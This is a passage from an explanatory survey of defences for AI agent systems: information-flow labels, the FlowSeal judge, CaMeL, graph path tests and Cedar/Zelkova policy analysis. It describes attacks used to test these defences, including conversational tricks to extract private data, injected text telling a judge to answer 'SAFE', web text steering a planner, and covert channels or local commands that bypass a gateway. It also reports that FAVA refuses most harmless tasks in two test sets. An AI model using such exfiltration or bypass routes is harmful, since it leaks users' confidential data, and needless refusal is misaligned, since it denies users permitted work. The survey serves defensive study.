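Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the judge wrongly answers "SAFE". The judge is a trusted subject in Bell and LaPadula's sense, because the proof assumes that its "SAFE" answers are correct. Bell required a demonstration of correctness, whereas the evidence for a language model is a measured error rate.

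Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal by having outsiders try to get private information from an agent through ordinary conversation. In one attack, the outsider shares a document and leaves a section blank for the agent to complete, so that the disclosure looks like routine teamwork. FlowSeal cut the leakage of sensitive items in this attack from 52.2 to 0.5 per cent. In another, the outsider lists true and false statements about a person and asks the agent to delete the false ones, which reveals the true ones. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack obtained 34.7 per cent of the sensitive items from an agent with an earlier defence and none from one with FlowSeal.

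Across all the tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0 and 3.3 per cent of sensitive items. It completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative. These figures are for the whole system, in which other checks also block messages, so the judge alone may make more mistakes.

A low rate can still be too high for a secret that many people ask about. If an item has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking in each conversation, and the conversations are independent, the chance that it leaks at least once in 100 conversations is

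1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent.

Shim and colleagues also excluded prompt injection from their study. An attacker who can influence the proposed text the judge reads might add an instruction to answer "SAFE". The judge doesn't see the agent's conversation, which removes one way to mislead it, but the study doesn't show how well it resists text written to deceive it. A firm would do better to use such a judge only to refuse messages, or to decide which ones a person must check.

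### Wrong labels

None of these systems can correct a label that was wrong from the start. Costa and colleagues assume that only the sender and recipients of an email are allowed to read it, although someone may have shared it more widely. They also mention marking a document as trusted after an injection detector has passed it. The label would then be only as reliable as the detector, however strict the later checks. Zhou and Zhang note that information-flow schemes depend on accurate labels, sound release rules and a clear decision about who may grant exceptions.

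The best approach is to treat unlabelled data as both secret and untrusted, because mistakes will then usually block legitimate work instead of causing a leak. If a mailbox or document store already records who may see each item, software can use that list of readers as the confidentiality label, but the list doesn't show whether the item's author is honest.

### Lost usefulness

Cautious labels make the loss of usefulness worse, and the loss is already large. The same pattern appears in TypeGuard, a system that checks an agent's code before running it, whose results Garby and colleagues report:

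| System | Test | Completed, checks off | Completed, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, with GPT-4o | AgentDojo, average of four areas | 61% | 50% |
| CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 | AgentDojo, banking | 67% | 38% |
| TypeGuard | AgentDojo, Slack | 71% | 38% |
| SPA | AgentDojo | 53% | 29% |
| SPA | AgentDojo, several requests in a row | 63% | 35% |

Defenders of these systems answer that some of the tasks should fail. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and a strict policy should block payments prompted by an untrusted file. A user who wants the payment can approve it. This answer is reasonable for payments but less so for routine work in which nearly all the useful information comes from outside sources.

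Better models reduce another part of the loss in task completion. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that running CaMeL in each agent lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and by 0.85 for those two. A stronger model still can't complete a task that the policy forbids, but these tests used no additional policies, so they measure how well models handle planning in advance.

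### Plans that depend on untrusted data

Some tasks can't be planned in advance because the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Costa and colleagues put 44 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43 per cent of its Slack tasks in this category, compared with 5 per cent of its office tasks and 10 per cent of its travel tasks.

A CaMeL program can branch depending on the data, but only if the planning model wrote those branches in advance. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from committing to a program too early. In some cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the program continued as if the dates were correct.

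FIDES is more flexible because its planning model can take one step, run a restricted query on the result and then choose the next step. This works when the possible answers are few and known in advance, such as yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting. It doesn't help with requests such as "do what my manager's email asks". For those, someone has to approve the actions, or the firm has to trust the sender and be able to verify the sender's identity.

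Labels also don't show whether a statement is true, so neither CaMeL nor Randori stopped payments based on falsified documents. In the Orchard job, labels could show the analyst that a growth figure in the summary came from a web page, but the analyst would still have to check whether it was correct.

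## How can a permission scheme be checked before agents use it?

Labels and monitors work while an agent is running, but the firm can look for mistakes earlier, using only the list of who may read, message and send what. It needs to verify that confidential findings can't leave without passing a check, that strangers' text can't cause a protected action without passing one, and that the agents' credentials allow only what the analyst approved.

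### Drawing the arrows

Suppose a developer has set up the planner, summariser and mailer for the Orchard job without any release check. An arrow from x to y means that information can move from x to y:

| Permission | Arrows |
|---|---|
| The planner may read the records | records → planner |
| The planner and summariser may exchange messages | planner → summariser, summariser → planner |
| The planner and mailer may exchange messages | planner → mailer, mailer → planner |
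| The summariser and mailer may exchange messages | summariser → mailer, mailer → summariser |
| The summariser may fetch web pages | websites → summariser, summariser → websites |
| The mailer may send email | mailer → inboxes |

A fetch needs two arrows because the request carries text out. A link between two agents also needs two, even if one only gives orders. Parisel explains that an agent that delegates a task gets something back, such as a result or a file, that can influence what it does next.

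No agent here may both read the records and send mail, so a reviewer who looked at one agent at a time would find nothing wrong. To find combinations, start with the records and keep adding whatever an arrow leads to:

1. The records lead to the planner.
2. The planner leads to the summariser and the mailer.
3. The summariser leads to websites, and the mailer leads to inboxes.

One route out is therefore records → planner → summariser → mailer → inboxes, and a shorter one skips the summariser. The search follows each arrow only once, so it stays fast even with thousands of agents. It's the calculation that produces Logrippo's labels, run from a single starting point.

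### Deleting the release check

The analyst wants some findings to reach Orchard, so the firm can't remove every route and instead wants each one to go through a release check. Here the check is the trusted sending program, which emails the approved text once, to Orchard's address in the firm's directory. The arrow from the mailer to inboxes becomes mailer → release check → Orchard.

To test the new design, delete the release check from the graph, along with its arrows, and search again. Any route that avoided the check would still be there. In general, for a starting point s, a destination t and a check c:

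every path from s to t passes through c exactly when no path leads from s to t after c is deleted.

The Orchard design fails because, with the release check removed, the search still finds a path from the records through the planner and the summariser to websites. The summariser could include a confidential finding in a web search, and a check on email would not detect it.

The firm can fix this by removing the summariser's permission to fetch pages. Instead, a small program fetches them before the job starts, using search terms the analyst wrote, and the summariser reads the saved copies. The test now passes, but the graph doesn't include the analyst, who has to keep confidential findings out of the search terms.

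### Following text from the web

The same test works for untrusted text, with web pages as the starting point and protected actions as the destinations. Choosing which records to read is a protected action because the analyst said web pages must not affect it. The planner makes that choice, so the graph gets the arrow planner → choice of records.

Sending the email is also protected, because in the release check the analyst approves the text and the address comes from the directory. The directory must therefore be in the graph too, since an agent that could edit it could change the address.

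With the release check deleted, text from a web page can still pass from the saved copies to the summariser, then to the planner, and affect the choice of records. An injected instruction could make the summariser send the planner a request for Larch's files. Removing the arrow from the summariser to the planner isn't enough, because the text could go through the mailer instead. The firm has to block every message to the planner, including error messages from the other two agents.

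| Design | Start | Deleted | What the search reaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release check | Records | Nothing | Planner, summariser, mailer, websites, inboxes | Fail |
| Release check on email | Records | Release check | Planner, summariser, mailer, websites | Fail |
| Summariser reads saved pages | Records | Release check | Planner, summariser, mailer | Pass |
| Summariser reads saved pages | Web pages | Release check | Fetching program, saved pages, summariser, mailer, planner, choice of records | Fail |
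| No messages to the planner | Web pages | Release check | Fetching program, saved pages, summariser, mailer | Pass |

The last design also passes the test that starts from the records, because removing arrows can't open a new path. But it requires the planner to pick all the extracts before the summariser starts. A firm that finds this too strict could allow the messages and use ordinary code to confine the planner to Orchard's records. The test would still report a path, and someone would have to decide that a web page could harmlessly influence which of Orchard's records the planner reads.

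If a lawyer and the analyst must both approve a release, the firm should test the scheme by deleting one check at a time. Deleting both together shows only that every release passes at least one of them.

A new arrow can open a path, so the firm has to repeat the tests whenever it adds one. If agents can pass on permissions, they add arrows themselves, so the graph has to include every arrow the rules could ever produce. An algorithm can find all of these arrows for take-grant rules, but no algorithm can do so for every set of rules.

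Drawing all the arrows in the graph is harder than searching it. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) scanned the code of 67 real agent projects and found 23,866 places that might perform a security-sensitive operation. Many may be harmless, but there are too many for anyone to list from memory. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) mentions several other programs that extract such information from code, including AgentProof, which checks the structure of workflow graphs, and AgentRaft, which looks for tools that expose more data than they should.

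### Does the credential allow more than the policy?

An arrow shows that the mailer can send something, but not what it can send or to whom. The firm therefore has a second obligation, which the survey by Zhou and Zhang writes as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧.

Suppose the firm had given the mailer an ordinary OAuth token instead of building the release check:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Orchard job |
|---|---|---|
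| P | The approved policy | Send the approved summary to Orchard once |
| M(P) | The credentials and checks that carry it out | A token with the scope `mail.send` |
| E(M(P)) | Everything those controls allow | Any text to any address, any number of times |
| α | A translation into the policy's terms | A message to a certain address becomes "disclose this text to Larch" |
| ⟦P⟧ | Everything the policy allows | Disclose the summary to Orchard, at most once |

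The condition fails because only the left side includes disclosing the summary to Larch. The scope `mail.send` can't specify a recipient, so a grant to email one client has become permission to email anyone.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* proves that passing a restriction to a system that can't express it can expand the set of allowed effects but never shrink it, as long as the permitted actions stay the same. A chain of checks enforces the original policy only if every restriction keeps its meaning each time it passes from one system to the next.

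The release check restores the condition because the mailer can then send only one text, to one address, once, unless it also keeps a token that works directly with the mail server. To check the "once" part, both sides of the formula have to describe whole histories instead of single actions. The policy allows a history with no message or one message, so controls that allow two would violate the condition.

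Zhou and Zhang say that software can check the condition if three things hold:

- The policy and the tools' effects are written in a language simple enough for an algorithm to decide such questions, for example Datalog.
- The translation α never leaves out a possible effect. If an address might be a mailing list, α has to count everyone who might be on it.
- The agents' programs have no way to act outside the checks.

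The second condition depends on knowing what each tool does. *Access Control for Agentic AI* gives every tool an *effect contract*, a signed description of everything a call might cause. If C is the set of effects that the grant allows, the argument for safety takes two steps:

actual effects of the call ⊆ effects in the contract ⊆ C.

The contract must guarantee the first inclusion, and the monitor checks the second before the call runs. A contract can cover particular arguments, such as sending to Orchard, or only the tool as a whole. If it describes the tool only as sending mail to anyone, the monitor rejects every call under a grant that names Orchard, which is safe but blocks useful work.

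A contract that omits an effect is more dangerous because the check still passes with no sign of the error. The paper proposes tying each contract to one version of a service and withdrawing it if the service violates the contract. For an outside service whose code nobody can inspect, the contract is still partly an educated guess.

### Asking a solver

Once both policies use the same terms, a program can compare them for every possible request. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage, has done this for its customers' access policies for years. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe its tool, Zelkova, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula and passes the formulas to an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

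In their example, policy X lets students read an exam, and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and its answers. Policy Y lets anyone read anything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. To find out whether X is at most as permissive as Y, the solver looks for a request that satisfies

X and not Y.

The query "X and not Y" has no solutions, so policy Y allows everything that policy X allows. The reverse query, "Y and not X", has many solutions, such as a stranger reading the class list. Policy Y has made the folder public, which its author probably didn't intend.

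For the mailer, X would be what the token allows, and Y would be what the analyst approved. The solver would return a request such as "send, to Larch". The same comparison can test any limit that users can write as a policy, so they don't need a separate language for stating what they want to prove.

Some of these questions are very hard in theory because policies can contain wildcards. But Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99 per cent of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds.

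### Cedar and agents' tools

AWS later designed a policy language, Cedar, to support this kind of analysis. Its rules permit or forbid requests, and Cedar refuses any request that a rule forbids or that no rule permits. According to *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024), no earlier authorisation language had a translation into logic that the solver could always decide and that always gave the right answer.

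In March 2026, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced, the company began offering Cedar policies for AI agents to all customers of its AgentCore service. A gateway between the agents and their tools checks each call against the policies. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* shows what the analysis returns when somebody edits a policy. An agent in a shop could give a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order contained limited-edition products. The edit changed the exception to orders that contained such products *and* exceeded 200 items. The tool compared the two versions:

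| Action | New policy compared with the old one |
|---|---|
| Process a refund | Equivalent |
| Apply a bulk discount | More permissive |

The added condition narrowed the exception, so it loosened the rule even though it looks like a restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items used to be refused and would now get the discount.

The service also lets an administrator describe a policy in ordinary language, which a language model translates into Cedar. The analysis then checks for signs of a bad translation. It would flag a rule that applies only to customers who are both gold and platinum members, because that rule can never permit anything. It would also flag a rule that applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, because that covers every order. But it would miss a refund limit of $5,000 where the administrator wanted $500, because the rule is consistent. Only a person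 or a separately written limit could reveal that mistake.

### What AWS has proved about the tool

An analysis tool can itself contain errors. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) uses Lean to verify five Cedar analyses, including one that compares two policies. The proofs show that the analyses are *sound*, so if one reports that a policy never allows something, no request is an exception. They also show that the analyses are *complete*, so if one reports a violation, it can produce a real request that demonstrates it. According to Torlak, Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so it may raise false alarms.

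The supporting framework took 158 hours to program and 505 hours to prove correct, and the proofs exposed subtle bugs. The proofs assume that the SMT solver is correct, and they cover only the version written in Lean, while AWS's service runs a translation into the programming language Rust. AWS compares the two versions every day on random inputs. Torlak works for AWS, but the company has published the Lean code, so outsiders can run the proofs.

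Some research systems for agents avoid the second gap by running the same code that their proofs cover. *LEANGUARD* (2026) writes its rules as Lean definitions, which the monitor executes directly. It also treats a failed lookup as an error and refuses the action. For example, a rule might allow a payment if the supplier is not on a list of suspects. If the monitor treated a failed lookup as "not on the list", the payment would go through.

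### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that this limits its use for work that depends on the order of actions. A rule such as "send once" would need a counter kept outside Cedar. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files that developers write for coding agents and found that 90 per cent of projects had rules about order, such as running the tests before saving a change.

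FAVA searches a graph for forbidden paths, much like the Orchard test, but repeats the search before each action. A language model turns the task into a graph of data, tools and destinations, and a solver spreads labels such as "secret" along the arrows. If a secret would reach a forbidden destination, the solver returns the path. The guarantee applies only to the finished graph, so it doesn't cover anything the model left out. FAVA also refuses when the task looks risky, even if it finds no forbidden path. In two of the four test sets, it allowed only 3 of 72 harmless cases. It made no mistakes on 190 cases that came with labelled records of the agent's steps.

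*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that changing a policy can have surprising results when the policy limits how often a permission can be used. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and the monitor tries the permission for B before the one for A. Someone then widens the permission for B to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer delete B, as the original policy allowed. The permission for A is still unused, so the agent can delete A a second time, which the original policy forbade.

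Agenra tries to prove that every sequence of calls the old policy allowed will still work under the new one. Shivakumar and colleagues tested it on 51 policy changes they wrote. It approved all 21 that kept every job working and none of the 30 that didn't. But a change can keep every job working and still be unsafe. In an application that sends a report to one person, raising the limit from one message to two broke nothing but allowed a second message. A firm needs to check separately that the new policy stays within what somebody approved.

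### What testing adds

Tests can find faults in the parts that a proof assumes are correct. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) reports that the proofs uncovered 4 bugs and that testing with automatically generated inputs uncovered 21 more. For the Orchard job, a test could reveal that the real mail server accepts a second address hidden in the subject line, a behavior that the firm's description of the server might omit. Unlike a graph, tests also show whether the agents can still do useful work.

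A benchmark such as AgentDojo tests an agent's behaviour in a sample of runs. If the mailer writes only to Orchard in every run, it gets a perfect score even if it still has permission to write to anyone. Zhou and Zhang point out that ordinary runs may also never include the lost replies and simultaneous requests that break a shared limit. They want benchmarks to record which unauthorised effects remain possible, as well as what the agent did.

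Even for the behaviour it samples, a clean result proves less than it seems to. If an agent fails in a fraction p of runs, independently each time, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

An agent that fails in 0.3 per cent of runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. In 100,000 real jobs it would fail about 300 times. This estimate assumes that real jobs resemble the test runs, but attackers deliberately make them differ. An attacker who adapts to a particular defence will usually succeed more often than a fixed list of attacks, so the measured attack success rate is only a minimum, as in tests of covert channels.

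A firm can test for unused permissions by running a script instead of the model. The script uses the mailer's credentials to try actions the policy forbids, such as writing to Larch, changing one word of the summary or sending it twice. This finds excess access even if a model would never have used it, but it covers only the requests on the script's list. *AutoCedar* (2026) notes that a solver compares two Cedar policies over every request they could receive. The firm should use both methods, because the solver checks the written policies and the script checks the installed system.

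### What each check takes for granted

| Check | What it can establish | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Path and cut test | Every release passes the release check | The graph contains every route, including routes through tools and covert channels, and the release check is correct |
| Comparison of effects | The controls allow nothing beyond the policy | Tool descriptions are accurate, every action meets a check, and no covert channel exists |
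| Solver query | One policy allows no more than another | The solver is correct, and every real request goes through the policy with accurate details |
| Proof about a monitor | The monitor follows its rules | The surrounding code is correct, and no action bypasses the monitor |
| Tests | The system behaved correctly in the cases tried | Other cases will turn out the same way |

AWS's analysis covers only calls that go through its gateway. An agent that can also run commands on its own machine may be able to bypass the gateway and send data directly.

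The package store in the OpenAI incident shows how a graph can omit a covert channel. A reviewer who saw that agents could only fetch packages would have drawn arrows from the store to each agent, but the graph also needed arrows from each agent to the store.

The release check needs the closest review, because all the approved routes go through it. Its rules can easily be incomplete. In their report application, Shivakumar and colleagues first let the agent send Alice any text labelled public, which allowed it to send her public text unrelated to the report. They then required the text to come from the program that removes private fields. An attacker's document could go through that program too, so they also required the program's input to be the report itself. A solver or proof assistant would not have found either gap unless somebody had written down the missing requirement.

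Shajari points out that a policy can't enforce a requirement if no software can reliably tell when an agent has broken it. The firm can verify that the summary goes only to Orchard, but the analyst still has to judge whether it contains anything Orchard shouldn't know.
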